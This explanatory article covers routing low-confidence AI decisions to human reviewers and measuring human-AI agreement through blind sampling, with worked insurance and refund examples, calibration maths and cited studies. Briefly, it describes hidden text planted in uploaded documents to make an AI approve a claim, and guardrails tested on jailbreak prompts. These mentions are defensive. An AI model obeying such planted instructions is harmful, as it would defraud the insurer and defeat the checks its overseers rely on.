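# Sending doubtful AI outputs to people and measuring how often people and AI agree

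## What do escalation and dual assessment do, and why are they used together?

Organisations use AI systems to make judgements that people used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, what mark an essay deserves, or whether a post breaks a website's rules. Many keep people involved through both escalation and dual assessment. In escalation, the system passes a case to a person to decide, usually because the system's own estimate of being right is low. In dual assessment, the system and a person judge the same cases independently, and the organisation compares their answers to estimate how often they agree and where the system fails.

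Escalation and dual assessment both have a person and a machine judge the same case, but for different purposes. Escalation is meant to improve the decisions on particular cases. Dual assessment estimates how good the decisions are in general, so a sample of cases is enough.

### One insurer, two checks

Suppose a home insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and has an AI system that labels each one "pay", "refuse", or "ask for more documents". A customer reports a stained kitchen ceiling and attaches photographs and a plumber's invoice. The policy covers damage from a burst pipe but not from one that has been seeping for months. The system outputs "pay" with a confidence score of 0.93.

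A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely an output is to be right. Scores are well calibrated if they match actual accuracy. For example, about 93% of the outputs that score around 0.93 should turn out to be right.

The insurer sends any claim that scores below 0.80 to a person. The ceiling claim clears this threshold, so the insurer pays it without anyone there deciding the case, and the system's output is called a released output. A second customer has a similar stain, but the plumber's invoice mentions old corrosion, and the system outputs "refuse" with a score of 0.62. The claim goes to a reviewer, an employee who decides escalated cases, and the reviewer's decision is final regardless of the system's output.

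Over the month, 8,000 claims score 0.80 or more and 2,000 score less. The system's coverage, the share of claims it decides by itself, is therefore 80%, and the escalation rate is the remaining 20%. If 240 of the 8,000 released outputs are wrong, the selective risk, which is the error rate among released outputs only, is 3%. A higher threshold would normally lower both coverage and selective risk. The right threshold depends on the cost of a wrong decision compared with the cost of a reviewer's time.

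Meanwhile, the insurer draws 500 of the 10,000 claims at random, whatever their scores. Each gets a blind assessment, in which an assessor judges the claim from the same documents without seeing the system's answer or score. The draw can include the ceiling claim, even though the customer already has the money, because the purpose is mainly to compare the two answers, not to change the outcome.

Exam research gives a reason to keep assessments blind. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a study of how examiners re-mark scripts, notes that two examiners agree more when the second knows how the first marked. The second examiner may be making good use of the first one's notes or may be swayed by the first one's marks, but either way the extra agreement doesn't come from independent judgements. A reviewer who sees the AI's "refuse, 0.62" at the top of a file is in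 the same position, so reviewers' decisions on escalated claims are a poor substitute for blind assessments.

Lin's *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs* describes both checks running on one system at Instacart, a large North American grocery delivery company. Instacart uses language models to fill in product details such as flavour or sheet count. It then prompts the model to judge whether each extracted value is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the confidence score. Human auditors review and correct the low-scoring values. Separately, the company periodically samples the results for new products and has either people or another language model evaluate them, to catch drops in quality. Evaluation by a language model is not dual assessment in the full sense. Lin gives no figures for how many errors each check finds.

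### Different reasons for sending a case to a person

So far the only trigger has been a low score for the answer. Insurers and other operators also run guardrails, which are separate filters, often classifiers, that check an AI system's inputs or outputs. Suppose the insurer's guardrail scans uploaded documents for hidden text telling the AI system to approve the claim. For one invoice, the guardrail returns "clean" with a confidence of only 0.55, while the sorting system returns "pay" at 0.97 for the same claim.

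Planted text may have produced the answer's score of 0.97, yet an insurer that escalates on that score alone would release this claim. If the answer's score triggers escalation, the reviewer must decide whether the policy covers the damage; if the other score does, the reviewer must decide whether someone has tampered with the document.

The closest parallel to this distinction in the technical literature is about where to place the mechanism that withholds an answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a "separated" rejector, which decides whether a case reaches the predictive model, with a "dependent" rejector, which uses the model's output and usually a confidence measure derived from it. A separated rejector works with any model but has no information about that model's mistakes. A guardrail on incoming documents sits in front of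 the model in much the same way. The parallel is loose, because the separated rejectors in the survey mostly screen for cases unlike the training data, whereas guardrails look for dangerous or forbidden content.

Some escalations have nothing to do with doubt. The insurer may send a person every claim above £50,000, and any claim where the customer asks for human review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) separates stakes from doubt. In its model, a language-model agent estimates its probability of being correct and escalates if that estimate falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of human labour. The estimate therefore reflects doubt, while the threshold reflects stakes. Sending all claims above £50,000 to a person is equivalent to setting a threshold for them that no estimate can reach. A customer's request affects neither the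 estimate nor the threshold, because it concerns what the insurer owes the customer.

The insurer needs to log why each case went to a person. If reviewers overturn 30% of the low-scoring claims and 3% of the large ones, a single overturn rate for the whole queue is of little use for judging where the threshold should be.

### Why each check needs the other

Leave the guardrail, the large claims and the customers' requests aside, and the month's 10,000 claims fall into four boxes.

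| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.80 or more), released | 7,760 | 240 |
| Not confident (below 0.80), escalated | 1,400 | 600 |

Escalation sends the 2,000 claims in the bottom row to reviewers. If the reviewers are right every time, which is a generous assumption, they correct 600 of the month's 840 errors, or 30 for every 100 claims they review. The random draw of 500 claims is a far less efficient way to catch errors. It finds about 42, or roughly 8 per 100 claims, and escalation would have sent about 30 of those to a reviewer anyway. An insurer that relied on sampling alone would know that its system was wrong 8.4% of the time but would let nearly all of those errors take effect.

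Escalation cannot find any of the 240 claims in the top right-hand box, because they received high scores and so are never escalated to a reviewer. Worse, their number can grow without affecting the reviewers' queue. Suppose a big plumbing firm changes its invoice template, and the system begins to misread 400 claims a month that it used to get right, while still giving them high scores. The insurer escalates the same 2,000 claims as before and its reviewers overturn the same 600, but the selective risk rises from 3% to 8%. In the random draw, the expected number of confident errors rises from 12 to 32, though the actual count may differ by several by chance, and this increase gives the insurer a reason to investigate.

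Errors of this kind are to be expected. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may be at risk of a wrong prediction. The case may be ambiguous, as with the corroded pipe, where the available information does not settle the answer, or it may be novel, meaning it differs greatly from the training data. They warn that many models do badly at extrapolating, and that a rejector that relies on the model's confidence is only as good as that confidence measure. If the score stays high on unfamiliar invoices, the threshold will not send them to a person.

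The sample also provides the only check on calibration above the threshold, where the insurer acts on the AI's output without asking anyone. Reviewers' decisions on escalated claims could show, at best, whether the AI is right about 62% of the time when a claim scores 0.62, but not whether it is right about 93% of the time when a claim scores 0.93.

### Chow's reject option

The literature has described the asymmetry between the two rows of the table since the early days of machine reading. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for a machine to recognise characters on cheques and other business documents. It had a channel for each possible character and another for rejection, which the machine could use when the data were ambiguous. Chow assigned a penalty to each outcome and normally made the penalty for a misreading much larger than the one for a rejection,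 because he considered undetected errors the most serious concern in such a machine. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala, includes that paper and its 1970 sequel.

In the 1970 paper, written at IBM, Chow gave the rule in its lasting form. The system calculates the probability of each possible answer given the data and rejects the case if the highest probability is below $1 - t$, where $t$ is the largest chance of error one will tolerate on a single case. The insurer's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to $t = 0.20$. Rejected cases go for special handling such as a rescan or manual inspection. Chow observed that errors seldom fall by as much as rejections rise, because rejecting doubtful cases also throws out answers that would have been correct. For the insurer, these are the 1,400 claims in the bottom left-hand box.

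Chow also pointed out that rejections are easy to count, since each is an explicit decision of the machine, while finding an error usually takes human inspection. The paper then offers a way around the inspection, and this is the best argument there is against bothering with dual assessment. Let $R(\tau)$ be the share of cases that the machine rejects when the tolerance is $\tau$. Then the share of all cases that it accepts and gets wrong at tolerance $t$ is

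$$E(t) = -\int_0^t \tau \, dR(\tau).$$

A case that the machine would only just accept at tolerance $\tau$ has a probability $\tau$ of being wrong, so adding up these probabilities over all the accepted cases gives the expected number of errors. A released claim with a score of 0.93 contributes 0.07 of an expected error. If the insurer's 8,000 released claims have an average score of 0.97, the insurer can estimate 240 errors without anyone reviewing the files.

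The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the scores are the true probabilities. If the average score is 0.99 but the actual accuracy is still 97%, the formula gives 80 errors when there are 240. Dual assessment measures the real trade-off between errors and rejections, which Chow advised obtaining, "though laboriously", and comparing with the theoretical one to test the model's assumptions.

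There is evidence that the assumption often fails for language models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models of the GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 generation on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, abusive comments and films. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no outside information about its likely accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Even an estimate that is close on average can be far off in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but the gap ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on abusive comments. These estimates are inferred from behaviour, unlike the scores the insurer uses, so the figures do not apply directly to those scores, but they are a reason not to rely on a system's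 confidence without checking it.

Forty years after Chow's sequel, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the reject option the name "selective classification". They describe it as a pair of functions: $f$, which gives an answer, and $g$, which is 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it does not. (They also allow values in between, for random choices.) Coverage is the average of $g$ over all cases. Risk is the average loss on the released cases:

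$$\Phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\Phi}.$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For the insurer, $\Phi$ is 0.8 and the numerator is 240/10,000 = 0.024, so $R$ is 0.024/0.8 = 0.03. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls $R$ the selective risk.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that there is no general guarantee that raising the threshold will remove every confident error, so an insurer cannot rely on it to replace the sample. They construct a case in which a learner choosing among linear classifiers (a simple and common family of models) can ensure zero errors only by rejecting everything, even though a perfect rule exists and the data contain no noise. That is a worst case, and they prove much more favourable results under other conditions, but an insurer does not know in advance which conditions it is in.

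### Double marking and double reading

Dual assessment has older and less mathematical origins, in professions that found their own experts disagreed. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) traces worries about essay marking back to Edgeworth in 1888. In a 1962 study, 19 examiners marked the same English script shortly after a briefing meant to align their marking, and their marks for the essay ranged from 24% to 54%. Wiseman had proposed a remedy in 1949, in which four people mark each composition independently and their marks are added together. Wiseman wanted each marker to be self-consistent but did not want the markers to agree closely with one another, because their differences gave a more rounded picture of the work.

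Several English exam boards took up double marking in the 1960s and 1970s and later dropped it, as scripts multiplied and examiners became scarce. By the time of Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), none of the boards offering general qualifications in England used true double marking, and all of them checked marking by sampling instead. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes one such method. Senior examiners agree marks for "seed" scripts, which the board slips into each marker's work at random intervals, and the marker grades them without knowing that they are seeds. This method is closer than true double marking to what the insurer does, because the second judgement is used to monitor the marker and does not count towards the candidate's result.

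Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, recounts how American researchers tried to learn which type of X-ray image was best for detecting tuberculosis. Their results, published in 1947, showed no clear winner but striking disagreement among the five readers. That study and a follow-up in 1949 found that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. In 1950 Yerushalmy reported that a second, independent reading reduced errors, but the practice spread slowly. It could nearly double the workload, and independence was hard to achieve. Researchers at Britain's National Coal Board found that doctors tended to remember the doubtful films even several months later.

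This history matters for the insurer's table, which relied on someone knowing which outputs are right. The insurer has only an assessor's answer. If two assessors who judge the same claims blind agree on only 90% of them, a system that agrees with either one on 90% may be no worse than another assessor, and some of the system's apparent errors in the sample will be the assessor's mistakes.

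## How does a system estimate that its own output may be wrong?

The insurer's system gave one claim a score of 0.93 and another 0.62. How the insurer can get such scores depends on its access to the model. If it can see the probabilities the model computes while writing, it can derive a score from them. If it can't, it can ask the model how sure it is, or run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If it has enough past cases with known answers, it can also train a second model to predict when the first is wrong.

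### Probabilities behind the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the insurer makes the system answer with one of three tokens, standing for "pay", "refuse" and "ask for more documents". Only those three logits then matter, and the probability of option $i$ is

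$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest confidence score is the probability of the chosen answer, which is the largest probability the system assigns to any answer. It ignores how the remaining probability is spread across the other answers, so two claims can have the same score even when that spread differs.

| | Refuse | Pay | Ask for documents | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
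| First claim | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.24 bits |
| Second claim | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.34 bits |

The margin is the gap in probability between the chosen answer and the runner-up. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out the probability is over all the options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. The first claim is more doubtful by margin, because "pay" is a close runner-up, but the second is more doubtful by entropy. With only two options, the three measures always rank cases in the same order, so the insurer's choice of measure hardly matters for yes-or-no decisions.

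All three need token probabilities, which some commercial providers withhold. In 2026 several companies began to offer models that return probabilities as their main output. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call these "typed decision interfaces" in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. The developer supplies a question with fixed options and receives one probability per option. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity followed. According to *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, existing evaluations do not directly test the claim that the models' probabilities are calibrated.

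### Asking the model, and asking it again

Any model that writes text can state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 when asked, so this method needs no special access. But the number can be almost useless for estimating error. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict how 100 rolls of each would fall. Its stated confidence averaged 91 for dice whose descriptions carried no information and 0.4 for dice described only as weighted, although its predictions were about equally far off in both groups.

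The same model did little better on a more natural task than guessing dice rolls from a vague description. It predicted how 100 people had split when labelling each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its stated confidence averaged above 90, but its errors were about three times as large as sampling noise would explain.

Results for other models are more mixed. Grimbly's *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities when closed models answered short English questions. Grimbly tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the two signals were about equally well calibrated in English, but that stated confidence was worse calibrated in 16 African languages.

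How often a model repeats an answer is another signal that needs only its text output. A model that picks its tokens partly at random can answer the same question differently each time. The insurer can run the corroded-pipe claim ten times, and if seven runs return "refuse", the score is 0.7. This costs about ten times as much as a single run. It also doesn't catch errors the model makes every time, and a system that misreads the plumbing firm's new invoice template may well misread it in all ten runs.

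Counting works when the answers are labels, but if the system writes letters to customers, no two will match word for word. *Semantic uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy for this case. The method samples several answers, uses a language model to check which ones imply each other, groups those together, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten letters all differ in wording, but seven refuse the claim and three agree to pay it. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping them by meaning lowers it to 0.88 bits. The original method weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, so it needs token probabilities, but a simpler version counts the answers in each group.

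### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is separate from ranking, which is whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, so a score can be good at one and useless at the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $N$ outputs into bins by score, such as 0.9 to 1.0, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

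$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a score that carries no information.

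Suppose the system judges 100 claims and gets 60 right. It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every right answer and 0.91 to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.95 would release the 60 right answers and escalate the 40 wrong ones. But all 100 answers fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.958 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.358. An insurer that treated the scores as probabilities of being right and kept its threshold at 0.80 would release all 40 errors. Now suppose the system assigns 0.60 to all 100 answers. The ECE is 0, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

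Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before computing the probabilities. With two options and $T = 2$, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85. Platt scaling fits a rising curve that maps old scores to new ones. Both need cases with known answers, which the insurer's 500 blind assessments could supply. But a rising curve cannot change the order of the cases. In the African languages, Grimbly's Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the ranking unchanged. A low ECE after such a repair can therefore hide poor ranking. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) warns that a model can achieve a low ECE simply by being uncertain about everything, and recommends reporting AUROC or a similar measure alongside it.

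### A second model that predicts errors

Each signal so far is a single number, and improving the ranking requires new information. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from several signals combined whether a language model's moderation decision was right. Most of the team worked at Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers.

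The moderating model answers with one of four digits: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's definition doesn't settle the case. The researchers use the token probabilities to compute the top probability, the margin, the entropy and several variants, once over the five most likely tokens of any kind and once over the four permitted digits. They add the model's stated confidence, both as a number and as a band from "very low" to "very high". Two flags record whether the model answered 2 or 3.

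A ridge regression then learns from past cases. Case $i$ has features $f(x_i)$ and a label $z_i$, which is 1 if the moderating model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The regression chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl(z_i - w^\top f(x_i) - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises bad predictions and the second penalises large weights. The second penalty helps because entropy, margin and top probability carry nearly the same information. Without it, the regression could give them large weights that cancel out on the training cases but give bad predictions on new ones. A final step converts the result into a probability that the system's output is right, and cases below a threshold go to a person.

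Bachar and colleagues tested this on two datasets. One, from OpenAI, has 1,680 English texts that people had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death and military conflict, drugs and alcohol, and children's content. The moderating models belonged mostly to the GPT-4o and Gemini 2 generation. For gpt-4o-mini the results were these:

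| | Never escalate | Escalate on answer probability | Escalate on trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: cost | $127 | $138 | $38 |
| Text: cases escalated | 0 | 339 | 148 |
| Video: cost | $42 | $39 | $22 |
| Video: cases escalated | 0 | 110 | 80 |

On text, escalating based on the raw answer probability cost more than never escalating, because it sent so many correct decisions to people. The trained predictor raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.93 and cut escalations by more than half. The gain was smaller where the raw probability was already a good signal. For gpt-4.1-mini, the AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92.

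The dollar figures flatter escalation, though. If a missed error costs $c_e$ and a review costs $c_r$, the study's formula is

$$C = c_e \cdot \text{missed errors} + (c_r - c_e)\cdot\text{caught errors} + c_r\cdot\text{right answers escalated}.$$

The first term already excludes caught errors, so subtracting $c_e$ for them in the second term counts the same saving twice. The text test set contained 150 errors, so a cost of $127 for never escalating implies about 85 cents per error. The study's review cost is roughly 0.64 of that, or 54 cents. At this price, 148 reviews cost about $80, which is more than the reported total of $38. If each saving is counted once, the trained predictor costs roughly $120, close to the cost of never escalating, while the raw probability costs more than $180 in reviews alone. The predictor is still clearly cheaper than the raw probability, but at these prices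 it is much less clear that it saves money compared with never escalating.

Results on video were weaker. For six of the nine models, the predictor ranked errors slightly or clearly worse than the best single signal. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the best single signal had an AUROC of 0.75 and the predictor 0.68. With two of the models, escalating on the predictor cost more than never escalating, even by the generous formula. Some of this may be noise, because the video experiments had only about 800 training cases and 45 errors in each test set, but an insurer with a few hundred labelled claims would have similarly little data.

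Bachar and colleagues removed one family of features at a time from the text experiments. Removing the token probabilities usually worsened results the most. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%, so stated confidence carried some information that the probabilities lacked. The flags also helped, most visibly for two of the Gemini models.

Unlike a single score, the flags also give some indication of why a case is doubtful. Entropy, for example, is high both when the model lacks information and when competent people would disagree. Lail separates these two causes by using existing human labels to learn how far to trust the model's prediction on each item. In the sentence-pair experiment, Lail collected extra human labels for a tenth of the items to improve the estimate of how people split. Choosing items by how much information the model was estimated to lack removed 83%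 more error than choosing by entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did almost as well, so it is still unclear whether the more elaborate method is worth using.

Bachar and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning before answering. This made the models more confident but worse calibrated, so the researchers left it out of their reported results. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that the final token's probability depends on everything the model has already written. After a model writes three sentences arguing that a leak was gradual, it is almost certain to answer "refuse", whether or not the argument was sound.

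### How well calibrated are guardrails?

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an extreme case of this in a guardrail that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict on text and images. Almost all of its verdict scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between them changes very few verdicts. When Na limited it to flagging 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

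Guardrails that answer directly are often overconfident as well. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks, measuring confidence by the probability of the "safe" token relative to the "unsafe" one. The lowest average ECE for any guardrail was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. Several guardrails gave most of their verdicts scores between 0.9 and 1. The insurer's guardrail, which returned "clean" at 0.55, would be unusual among them, and a threshold on most of these scores would escalate few cases.

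Calibration could be far worse on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues tested guardrails on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. WildGuard classified these prompts well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. ECE also depended on which model had written the text being checked. For the original Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. An operator who replaces the model that a guardrail monitors may therefore need to recheck the guardrail's threshold.

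Attempts to fix the calibration helped only partly. Temperature scaling cut Llama Guard's average ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%. Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled cases. It feeds the guardrail a blank input, measures how far the output leans towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrects for that lean. This improved calibration on prompts for most guardrails, but it raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

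Results from 2026 look somewhat better, but the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guardrails on seven benchmarks and found average ECEs from 8.8% to 25.8%. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but its ECE was 13.8%. Llama Guard 3 ranked much less well but had an ECE of 9.5%, so an operator cannot infer a guardrail's calibration from how well it ranks content. The team's own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two.

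Na also built a guardrail that gives its verdict without written reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced that to 1.5%. Passing on the least confident half of cases lowered the error rate from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. Among those remaining cases, the error rate was 8.4% on images and 4.1% on text.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guardrail that, after such training, decided 73–78% of cases by itself on three benchmarks unlike its training data. A version without this training also did well on the cases it decided, but only by handing off far more cases. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training Llama Guard models to give consistent verdicts on reworded text cut their ECE by 35–40%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE remained high, at about 23% on one benchmark.

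### Who gets the unreliable scores?

A confidence score can work for most people but fail for some, and average figures can hide those failures. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, models had learned a shortcut that usually works. One task was to detect fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Patients with this fluid often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

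In all five datasets, releasing only the more confident outputs raised average accuracy, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose less or fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, releasing only the more confident half of outputs raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, releasing fewer outputs lowered accuracy for the worst-served group, because the model was wrong about those people more often when it was more confident.

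Raising a confidence threshold can lower a group's accuracy even when there is nothing strange in the scores. Each output's confidence can be written as a positive number if the output is right and a negative number if it is wrong. A threshold of $\tau$ then removes everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If a group's values form a bell curve centred above zero, raising $\tau$ removes proportionally more wrong answers than right ones, so accuracy rises. If the curve is centred below zero, the model is wrong about that group more than half the time, and raising $\tau$ increases the share of errors among the answers that remain. Jones and colleagues prove this for a wider family of symmetric curves. They also found that when models are trained to be about equally accurate for every group, a threshold helps all the groups, although such training requires knowing who belongs to which group.

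Unequal scores can also harm people by sending their correctly handled cases to a queue. Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 short requests, each in 51 languages, to three typed decision interfaces with a single probability threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a request for the time with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Overall, it cleared the threshold on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Released outputs were rarely wrong in any language, so the harm fell mainly on people who had to wait. Even among requests that an interface got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average.

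ECE did not reveal this. For gpt-6-luna, every language's ECE was within 1.8 points of English's. A model that is less confident in Swahili because it is less accurate there can be well calibrated and still have low coverage. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found something similar for Jev on Indonesian regional languages. Calibration was no worse than on standard Indonesian, and was better in two of three datasets, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

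Grimbly measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, while keeping its error rate no higher than its error rate on all the English questions. The model could answer 7.6%. If it had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 50.8%, so lower accuracy and poor ranking each accounted for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Recalibration made no difference.

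It is harder to tell whether the confidence signal itself is worse in those languages. The AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. But when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap nearly vanished, because confidence ranks hard questions badly in English too. When Grimbly instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but so did a difference in accuracy. We cannot tell from these data whether the model's confidence is a worse guide to its correctness in Yoruba or the questions are harder for it in that language, but the operator has to staff the same review queue in either case.

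Confidence scores do not always fail where training data is likely to be scarce. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) predicted that Jev would be poorly calibrated on Indian English dialect, but found a calibration error of 0.063 there, lower than the median of 0.157 on seven comparable tasks.

Giving each group its own threshold equalises only one measure at a time. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to aim for 5% selective risk, English still had 17 to 19 points more coverage than the average of the other languages. Translating requests into English beforehand shrank the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about one point, but English kept its lead at the 5% target. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey that reports calibration gaps by gender and age in speech-based health tests, cites a 2016 proof of a mathematical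 limit for groups that differ in how common the condition is. No score can be calibrated within each such group and also give them equal error rates at every threshold, unless it classifies every case correctly.

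## How doubtful must a case be before it goes to a person?

The insurer escalates claims that score below 0.80. Whether that threshold is sensible depends on how much a review and a mistake cost. For example, an online shop might use an AI system to approve or refuse refund requests. A reviewer's time costs the shop $2 per request, and a wrong decision costs it $20 on average.

### The cost rule

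If the system is 95% likely to be right about a request, releasing its answer costs the shop $1 on average, which is less than the $2 cost of a review. At 80%, releasing it costs $4 on average, so the review is worth paying for. Releasing and reviewing cost the same at 90%.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right, $c_l$ the cost of a review and $c_w$ the cost of a released error. Escalating is cheaper when $c_l < (1-p)\,c_w$, which rearranges to

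$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the scores are perfectly calibrated. It is Chow's rule with the tolerance $t$ set to the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The insurer's 0.80 is right if an error costs five times as much as a review.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review, so an organisation can set it without putting a price on an error. It needs to decide how many reviews it would pay for to prevent one error. If the answer is ten, the threshold is 0.90, and if it is fifty, the threshold is 0.98.

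The ratio can differ from case to case. If wrongly approving a refund costs the shop the amount of the refund, the threshold is 0.996 for a $500 refund and 0.60 for a $5 one. If the shop uses 0.90 for both, it will review too many small refunds and too few large ones.

Biased scores effectively shift the threshold. If every score is 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.85, and the shop releases requests that it should have reviewed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. A small bias costs little, though. The worst of the wrongly released requests has a true probability of 0.85, so it costs $3 to release and $2 to review, a loss of $1. The shop loses less on the others. If the requests lie evenly across the range, doubling the bias doubles both the number of misrouted requests and the average loss on each,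 which quadruples the total loss.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The example so far assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they decide 5% of escalated requests wrongly. Escalating a request then costs an average of $3, made up of $2 for the reviewer's time and $1 for the reviewer's mistakes, so it saves money only if releasing the answer would cost more than $3. The threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Releasing the answer to a request at 0.87 would cost an average of $2.60, so the shop would lose 40 cents by escalating it.

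With $e$ for the reviewer's error rate, the condition is $c_l + e\,c_w < (1-p)\,c_w$, or

$$p < 1 - e - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for a penalty when the expert is wrong and a further penalty for asking the expert at all.

Under the extended rule, the threshold never rises above $1 - e$, however costly an error is. If reviewers are right 95% of the time and the system is 97% likely to be right about a request, the system should decide it even when a large sum is at stake, because a reviewer would be more likely to get it wrong. An organisation that sends every large case to a person therefore needs a reason other than the size of the case, such as distrust of the scores or an obligation to give the customer a human decision.

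If there are only two possible answers and the scores are calibrated, the system's chosen answer is at least 50% likely to be right, so escalation never saves money when the threshold is 0.50 or lower. For example, if reviewers err on 10% of requests and a mistake costs only $5, the threshold is 0.50 and the shop may as well do without reviewers.

The error rate in the formula must be the reviewers' error rate on escalated cases, because a photograph that is unclear to the system can also be unclear to the reviewer. If reviewers err on 5% of all requests but on 20% of the escalated ones, the right threshold is 0.70, and a shop that uses 5% loses money on every request it escalates between 0.70 and 0.85. A later section covers measurements of how often reviewers err on escalated cases.

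### A fixed number of reviews a day

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers, so they base the threshold on how many cases those reviewers can handle rather than on costs. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and its staff can review 150. The obvious policy is to escalate the 150 lowest-scoring requests, which puts the threshold at the 15th percentile of the day's scores.

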